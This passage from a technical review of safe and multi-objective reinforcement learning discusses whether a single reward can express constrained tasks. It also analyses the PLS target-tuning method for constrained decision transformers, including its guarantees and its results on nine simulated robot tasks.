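This result depends on the definition of a task. If a task were only a policy that should be optimal, a single reward could express any deterministic stationary policy, for example by giving a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for every other action. Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as an ordering of policies because algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too. The choice of definition matters less for constrained problems, because the best policy often has to randomise, and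 a single reward can make such a policy tie for the best but never the only best one.

Their informal explanation is less convincing than their theorem. They suggest that maximising the worst component may require a policy to remember how much of each reward it has received. By the reduction theorem, the policy does not need this memory, because the objective depends only on expected totals.

### The reward hypothesis and its defenders

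Some researchers hold that a single reward is always enough, in line with the reward hypothesis that Sutton and Barto describe. Skalse and Abate summarise three papers that state exactly when a single reward is enough. A person whose choices between lotteries satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern maximises an expected utility, and each paper adds conditions to these axioms. Pitis (2019) considers preferences over state-policy pairs and lets the discount factor vary between transitions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) simplify the axioms and use termination probabilities instead of discounting. Bowling and colleagues (2022) start from preferences over finite trajectories and cover episodic, discounted and average rewards.

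These papers do not contradict Skalse and Abate, because a cap on an expected cost violates the axioms. The axioms imply that a random draw between two options cannot be better than both. With a cap of 0.625 expected collisions, "always fast" is forbidden and "always slow" delivers only 0.8. But a courier who chooses "always fast" with probability 5/8 and "always slow" otherwise meets the cap and delivers 1.55. Under the cap, this draw ranks above both of its options. No expected total reward can produce that ranking, even if the reward depends on the whole history, so enlarging the state would not help.

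A defender of the reward hypothesis can use the same example against the cap. In five out of eight episodes, the courier follows a plan that the cap would forbid if the courier always used it. If every collision does the same harm, a fixed penalty per collision treats them all alike, while a cap ignores collisions below the limit and rejects any policy that slightly exceeds it. Someone who can state that penalty needs only one reward. A cap makes more sense when a regulator limits the average for a whole fleet and the operator cannot change the limit. The disagreement is therefore about which aims are reasonable, which the mathematics does not settle.

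The impossibility result also has little bearing on the choice between two rewards and m, because it already applies to one reward and one cost. It justifies m = 2 but gives no further reason for m = 3. Extra rewards do not fix everything that a single reward cannot express. Skalse and Abate show that one reward cannot express the standard forms of risk aversion, even when the person cares about only one quantity. They also consider instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start state", for which a suitable reward exists in any one environment, but no single reward works in all of them.

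### When the trade-off is unknown during training

Sometimes nobody can choose the trade-off before training. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where governments plan for operations ten to fifteen years ahead but their priorities change in the meantime. They recommend learning a set of policies in advance, so a new government can switch to a suitable one without a period of poor performance.

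However, the trade-off can be unknown even with only two rewards. In the main text of Wachi and colleagues, the threshold b is unknown during training. They want one policy that works for every b from 0 to H, and the user adapts it to a particular threshold by changing the target returns.

Another example from Hayes and colleagues gives more support to the general setting. An agent controls traffic in part of a city, with pollution as one of its objectives. After training, a map of the results shows high pollution around a school, so the designers split the pollution objective into overall pollution and pollution near sensitive places, which adds one reward. The policy has to be retrained, but the definitions and the error theorem in the general setting still apply.

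Old records help with this only if they list the quantities separately. A courier episode with return vector (1.4, 1, 0.8) has a combined collision and energy cost of 1.8, but the two costs can't be recovered from that sum alone. For offline methods, this is a practical reason to record more components than the first version of the problem uses.

Separate components also make decisions easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that destroys a vase. With a single value function, it could report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With a separate value function for each objective, it could report that swerving would have almost removed the risk to the vase but raised the probability of hitting the family dog by 0.5 percentage points. The owner can then judge whether the robot misjudged the risk or gave it the wrong weight.

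Even with a complete set of value vectors, there may be no best policy to pick later. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, points out that the usual approach assumes that every preference can be represented by a utility function and that every utility function has an optimal policy. Both assumptions can fail. For example, no utility function can represent a general lexicographic preference, such as always putting fewer collisions first and using delivery only to break ties.

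The second assumption can fail even with finitely many states and actions. Suppose the courier's utility is its expected delivery if it has fewer than 0.625 expected collisions, and 0 otherwise. The courier can bring n as close to 1.25 as it likes without being allowed to reach 1.25, so for every allowed policy there is a better one. The constrained problem avoids this by using "at most" instead of "fewer than". Rodriguez-Soto gives conditions that guarantee an optimal policy exists, and other conditions under which some utility function has the same best policies as a given preference.

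### Counting objectives and constraints separately

The general problem of Wachi and colleagues has m rewards but maximises only one of them. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead allow m objectives and n safety constraints, each constraint with its own cost and threshold τ_j. Their problem is to

maximise V_1^r(π), …, V_m^r(π) subject to V_j^c(π) ≤ τ_j for j = 1, …, n,

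where V_i^r is the expected total of reward i and V_j^c is the expected total of cost j. The letter m therefore counts different things in different papers:

| Formulation | Maximised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Wachi and colleagues, main text | 1 | 1 cost, at most b |
| Wachi and colleagues, appendix | 1 | m − 1 costs, each at most b_k |
| Agnihotri, average-reward problems | 1 | m costs, each at most d_i |
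| Li, Shu and colleagues | m | n costs, each at most τ_j |

Li, Shu and colleagues keep constraints separate from the objectives because treating safety as one more objective does not guarantee a safe policy. The policy's safety would depend on the weights or preferences the user chooses.

They also warn against computing the Pareto-optimal policies first and then deleting the unsafe ones. If delivery is the courier's only objective, "always fast" is the only optimal policy without a collision cap. A cap of 0.625 rules it out, so no policy is left, although a policy with n = 1.25 is safe and delivers 1.55.

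This problem disappears if the designer includes the costs in the vector before computing the Pareto-optimal set. If a policy dominates a safe policy in the full vector of m + n components, its costs are no higher, so it is also safe. If no safe policy can improve on the original policy's objectives, the two policies must have the same objectives. Deleting unsafe policies from the larger set therefore keeps every combination of objectives that is Pareto-optimal among safe policies. A single reward vector, as in the general setting of Wachi and colleagues, can represent the full problem, and the designer needs to treat constraints separately only when choosing a policy.

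Li, Shu and colleagues also allow a constraint to apply to a single step, so one hazard can require several costs. Suppose the courier may have at most 0.4 expected collisions at each of its two steps, so it can go fast with probability at most 0.8 each time. A single cap of 0.8 on the total would also allow it to go fast with certainty at step 1, where the expected collisions would be 0.5, so expressing the rule exactly takes one cost for each step.

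Their algorithm learns by acting in an unknown environment with finitely many states and actions. It must be given one safe policy whose expected costs are known and strictly below their thresholds. In each episode, it computes a new policy using optimistic estimates of the rewards and calculates pessimistic upper bounds on that policy's costs. If any bound exceeds its threshold, the algorithm picks between the new policy and the safe one at random.

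For example, suppose the cap is 0.625 expected collisions. The known safe policy, "always slow", has 0 expected collisions, and the proposed policy might have as many as 1. The algorithm then uses the safe policy with probability (1 − 0.625)/(1 − 0) = 0.375, which keeps the expected number of collisions at or below 0.625.

Li, Shu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs and the policy it returns are safe in this sense. The returned policy's distance from the best safe trade-off, measured by a smooth Tchebycheff function, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. A second version explores without knowing the user's preference and can then compute a safe policy for any preference without exploring further.

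The numbers of objectives and constraints enter this error bound only through logarithms, but they have other costs. The first version runs m + 1 trajectories in every episode, one for the main policy and one for each objective. The bound also contains the factor

max_j d² / (τ_j − γ_j)²,

where γ_j is the known safe policy's expected cost and d is the number of steps to which each constraint applies. For the courier, with γ = 0 and a cap of 0.625 on total collisions, this factor is about 10. A cap of 0.125 raises it to 256. One additional constraint can therefore slow learning considerably if the known safe policy has little room under it.

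If no safe policy is known in advance, the algorithm must first find one and may violate the constraints while searching. The total violation by its main policies stays below a constant that does not grow with the number of episodes. In this case, the number of episodes the theory requires includes a term proportional to n.

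## The two-reward case: experiments with one reward and one safety cost

The error theorem for return-conditioned policies bounds how far a policy can miss its target, but the bound depends on constants that are unknown in practice. Wachi and colleagues therefore measure the error and correct for it. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe Reinforcement Learning (PLS), trains a constrained decision transformer (CDT) on fixed data and deploys it. It then adjusts the two target returns, R for the reward and G for the safety cost, to solve the constrained problem for a given cost threshold b.

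For a CDT, R is usually set to the highest reward return in the data and G to b. Wachi and colleagues fixed R this way and varied G. Depending on the task, the actual cost was above the target, far below it, or above it at some values of G and far below it at others.

The courier has the same problem. Suppose we ignore energy, the data come from a courier who tosses a fair coin at each step, and the trained courier goes slow whenever its target has become unreachable. The target (0.8, 0) then produces the value vector (0.8, 0), but (1.4, 0) produces (1.4, 0.5) and (2, 0) produces (1.7, 0.75), even though all three targets set collisions to zero. If the limit is 0.625 expected collisions, (1.4, 0) is safe and (2, 0) is not, but we can learn this only from a trial or a model of the environment.

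### Trying only targets that look safe

PLS searches a finite grid Z of target pairs z = (R, G). To measure a target, it runs the policy for 20 episodes and averages the rewards and costs. It then predicts the results for untried targets with two Gaussian processes, one for reward and one for cost. A Gaussian process gives each target a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ, and it assumes that nearby targets have similar results. At measurement j, the confidence interval for each target is μ ± α_j σ, where

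α_j = √(2 ln(|Z| j² π² / (6Δ))).

Here Δ is the allowed probability of failure, and π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. PLS keeps only the overlap of all the cost intervals so far, so a target's upper bound u(z) never rises and its lower bound ℓ(z) never falls.

The search begins with a target that the user knows to be safe, and its first phase widens the set of safe targets. Wachi and colleagues assume that the expected cost changes by at most L for each unit of distance d between two targets. A new target z′ joins the safe set if some z already in the set satisfies

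u(z) + L · d(z, z′) ≤ b.

For example, if b = 20, L = 0.5 and u(z) = 14, every target within distance 12 of z is safe. PLS then looks for safe targets whose measurement might enlarge the safe set further, using ℓ(z) in place of u(z) to judge this. It measures the one with the widest interval, and the phase ends when none of these intervals is wider than a tolerance ζ.

In the second phase, PLS raises the reward by repeatedly picking the safe target with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, μ + ασ. This favors targets whose estimated reward is high or uncertain.

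Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) introduced this search in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and used a version of it to choose spinal cord stimulation patterns for a patient with tetraplegia. In 564 trials over ten weeks, the search never tried an unsafe pattern and found patterns that worked better than the physician's best choice.

### The two guarantees

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every target that PLS tries has an expected cost of at most b. The proof is short. If every interval contains the true cost, then

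J_g(z′) ≤ J_g(z) + L · d(z, z′) ≤ u(z) + L · d(z, z′) ≤ b,

where J_g(z) is the expected cost under target z. Because training is offline, the guarantee covers the whole process from learning to operation, though only for the average cost.

The theorem requires a safe starting target, a correct value of L, and a Gaussian process that describes the cost correctly. The starting target may be harder to find than Wachi and colleagues suggest. They consider it easy because the user can choose small values of R and G. But in *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) ran CDT on eight navigation tasks with a budget of 25, and it exceeded the budget at every cost target they tried, down to 5, the top of the range from which Wachi and colleagues start their own searches. A small G alone did not produce a safe start, though a lower reward target might have.

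Haroon and Fleming change the training data instead of the target. They score whole recorded episodes for safety, then use 200 yes-or-no labels to certify that, with high probability, at most a chosen fraction of the selected episodes are unsafe. CDT became safe after retraining on a certified selection. The certificate covers only the training data, and the procedure issues none when the scores do not separate safe episodes from unsafe ones well enough.

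The second theorem of Wachi and colleagues concerns reward. Once the safe set is fully explored, PLS finds a target whose expected reward is within ℰ of the best after N measurements, where N is the smallest number with

4 √(C ξ_N ln(|Z| π² N² / (6Δ)) / N) ≤ ℰ.

C depends on the measurement noise, and ξ_N limits how much N measurements can reveal about the reward. "Best" means the best target that the search can reach from its start through safe targets, so PLS will not find a better one that lies beyond a wide unsafe region. The proof bounds the average shortfall over all the targets tried in the second phase, so at least one of them must be good enough. The published algorithm keeps the last target for long-term use, but the proof does not show that this one is good enough. Choosing the target with the best measured results would be closer to the proof.

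Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that even the best target may not give the best policy. With a limit of 0.625 expected collisions, the courier delivers 1.4 with its best safe target and 1.55 with the best policy. Choosing the target (1.4, 0) or (2, 0) with equal probability before each episode would also achieve 1.55, but PLS settles on one target and avoids (2, 0) as unsafe.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove that their algorithm converges to an optimal policy for a discounted problem with one cost. The algorithm keeps learning a model of the environment after deployment, and hands control to a conservative policy whenever the cost accrued so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, reaches the budget. They also prove that the algorithm satisfies the constraint with high probability in every episode. The proof assumes smooth dynamics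 with known constants, Gaussian noise, and a conservative policy that is safe under every plausible model of the environment. Wendl and colleagues cite the work of Wachi and colleagues as one way to obtain such a policy, so the two methods could be used together.

### Results on nine robot tasks

Wachi and colleagues compared seven methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with five runs per method and a cost threshold of b = 20. Each task name gives the robot and what it has to do. They scaled rewards so that 0 is the lowest reward return in the data and 1 is the highest. They divided costs by b, so a policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1.

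The untuned CDT and PLS use the same network design and settings but choose their targets differently. Of the other five methods, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag penalise cost with an adjustable weight, and CPQ treats actions outside the data as unsafe. COptiDICE estimates how often the best policy would visit each state and action, and CCAC takes the threshold as an input. For each task, the last column of the table gives the highest reward among whichever of these five methods were safe.

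| Task | PLS reward | PLS cost | CDT reward | CDT cost | Best safe reward, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 0.77 ± 0.10 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.41 ± 0.01 | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.47 ± 0.00 | **2.23 ± 0.00** | 0.00 |
| Car-Circle | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 0.88 ± 0.09 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Drone-Run | 0.59 ± 0.00 | 0.50 ± 0.44 | 0.57 ± 0.00 | 0.34 ± 0.29 | 0.19 |
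| Drone-Circle | 0.59 ± 0.00 | 0.90 ± 0.08 | 0.60 ± 0.00 | **1.12 ± 0.06** | 0.37 |
| Ant-Velocity | 0.98 ± 0.00 | 0.82 ± 0.19 | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 0.79 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.04 | 0.78 |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.15 ± 0.19 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.83 ± 0.01 | 0.42 ± 0.10 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.12 ± 0.26 | 0.14 |

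PLS is the only method whose mean cost is within the limit on every task. The untuned CDT exceeds the limit on Ant-Circle and Drone-Circle (in bold). CPQ exceeds it only on Hopper-Velocity, but its reward is above 0.25 on just one task, and a robot that barely moves can easily stay within the limit.

Wachi and colleagues also write that PLS earns the highest reward in most tasks. This is true among safe methods, where PLS leads on seven of the nine tasks and trails CDT by 0.01 on the other two. If unsafe methods count, it doesn't earn the highest reward on any task.

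Tuning lowered the cost on the three Circle tasks but also reduced the reward somewhat, most clearly on Ant-Circle. On Hopper-Velocity, where CDT used only 12% of its cost budget, PLS used 42% and raised the reward from 0.68 to 0.83. Most of the other gains over CDT are small, and the gain on Ant-Run is about as large as the spread between runs.

The spread across runs also matters for safety. On Ant-Velocity, the mean cost plus one standard deviation is 1.01, and on Drone-Run the standard deviation is nearly as large as the mean, so single runs may have exceeded the limit even though the averages did not. CDT's failure on Ant-Circle, by contrast, was almost identical in every run, so chance does not explain it.

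With b = 40 and the same trained networks, PLS was again safe on all nine tasks. CDT exceeded the limit only on Ant-Run, with a cost of 1.10. PLS had the highest safe reward on seven tasks, tied with CDT on one and trailed it by 0.01 on the other. The reward of PLS on Ant-Run fell from 0.78 to 0.70, although every target safe at 20 is also safe at 40. Loosening the limit cannot reduce the reward found by an exact search, so the drop must come from noise or an incomplete search.

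PLS has one large advantage in this comparison because it can try targets in the environment, while the six other methods learn only from the fixed data. The results show that trials help, but not that Gaussian processes are necessary. Wachi and colleagues do not test a simpler procedure, such as lowering G until the measured cost falls below b.

They also leave out BC-Safe, which imitates only the recorded episodes that stayed within the cost budget. According to *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), BC-Safe kept its cost below the limit on every task in that benchmark. Haroon and Fleming, also using a budget of 20, found it safe on twelve of fifteen tasks, including the four velocity tasks in the table above, but its reward on Hopper was about a third of the reward from imitating all the data. BC-Safe might have matched PLS on safety in several of these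 tasks, so its absence weakens the claim that only PLS is safe everywhere.

### Where the experiments leave the theory

The experiments set L = 0. In the expansion rule above, this would make every target count as safe as soon as one did. Wachi and colleagues presumably use a variant that Sui and colleagues describe for cases where L is hard to estimate. This variant counts a target as safe if its own upper bound is at most b. The safety proof still holds, because the intervals cover all targets at once, but the intervals for untried targets must start without a cap at b, unlike those in the paper's formula. With no separate limit on how fast the cost can change, safety depends entirely on the Gaussian process.

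That condition is hard to meet. The error theorem gives a reason to expect results to vary smoothly with the targets, but the exact covariance depends on quantities that the user does not know. The experiments use a standard kernel with preset length-scales, which determine how far apart two targets can be and still have similar results. The length-scale for the cost is 5 on every task. If the true cost changes more abruptly than that length-scale implies, the intervals will be too narrow.

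*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that users of such methods often replace the multiplier α with a convenient constant, which voids the guarantee and led to violations in the paper's simulations. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) proposes basing safety only on a known L and a bound on the noise, so that a poor choice of multiplier can slow the search but not make it unsafe. PLS could not adopt this remedy with L = 0. Wachi and colleagues warn that a few unsafe deployments may occur and report that PLS recovered quickly when it exceeded the limit during the search.

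Two other simplifications matter less. PLS models reward and cost as independent, although the error theorem allows them to be correlated. The cost intervals remain valid without the reward data, so ignoring the correlation loses information but does not weaken the safety guarantee. The network's input is also limited to the last 10 steps of episodes that run for 200 to 1,000 steps, whereas the error theorem assumes the full context. The shorter memory can make the policy worse, but PLS measures the same policy that it deploys.

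### Searching m target returns

Nothing in the search requires m = 2. Sui and colleagues already allow several safety functions and accept a point only if it is safe for all of them. The cost of adding rewards comes from the size of the grid. With 20 values for each target return, there are 20^m candidates. For Δ = 0.1, the multipliers are:

| Rewards m | Candidate targets | α at the first measurement | α at the 50th measurement |
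|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 4.19 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 4.86 | 6.26 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 5.44 | 6.72 |

The multiplier grows with the square root of the logarithm of |Z|, so going from two rewards to three widens the first intervals by only 16%, even though it multiplies the number of candidates by 20. Splitting Δ equally between two safety costs raises the multiplier for m = 3 from 4.86 to 5.00.

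Exploring the safe set is a bigger problem. The bound on the number of measurements in the first phase is at least proportional to the number of reachable safe targets plus one. If half of all candidates are safe and reachable, this factor rises from 201 to 4,001. The bound is a worst case, since each measurement also gives information about neighbouring targets, but that information fades after a few length-scales. With a length-scale of 5, a cost target that ranges from 0 to 40 spans eight length-scales, so adding one such cost makes the search space roughly eight times as large. Each measurement takes another 20 episodes. Wendl and colleagues describe safe Bayesian optimisation, which includes this search, as limited to a few parameters, which would allow two or three target returns but not ten.

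The transformer also needs more computation. It reads one state, one action and m target returns per step, so going from m = 2 to m = 3 lengthens its input from four items per step to five. The computation in its attention layers grows with the square of the input's length, so it increases by about 56%.

*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) tested a CDT on ten tasks, two with two costs (m = 3) and eight with three (m = 4), and counted a policy as safe only if every cost was within its limit. The CDT was safe on one task. This does not prove that the extra costs caused the failures, because most of the tasks differ from those of Wachi and colleagues. Two robots performed the same circling task with two costs and with three. When the third cost, a low-speed limit, was added, the largest normalised cost rose from 0.97 to 1.62 for the ball robot but fell from 1.21 to 1.08 for the car.

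Ni and colleagues also choose targets more carefully, but without trials in the environment. For each cost, a separate network learns from low-cost episodes which reward target is realistic given the remaining budget, and another network combines these predictions into a single reward target at every step. With this addition, a transformer was safe on six of the ten tasks, up from one, which suggests that choosing suitable targets still matters with three or four rewards. The full method, which also replaces the transformer with a faster type of network, was safe on all ten. Ni and colleagues do not include PLS in their comparison, so they do not test how well its search works with more than two targets.
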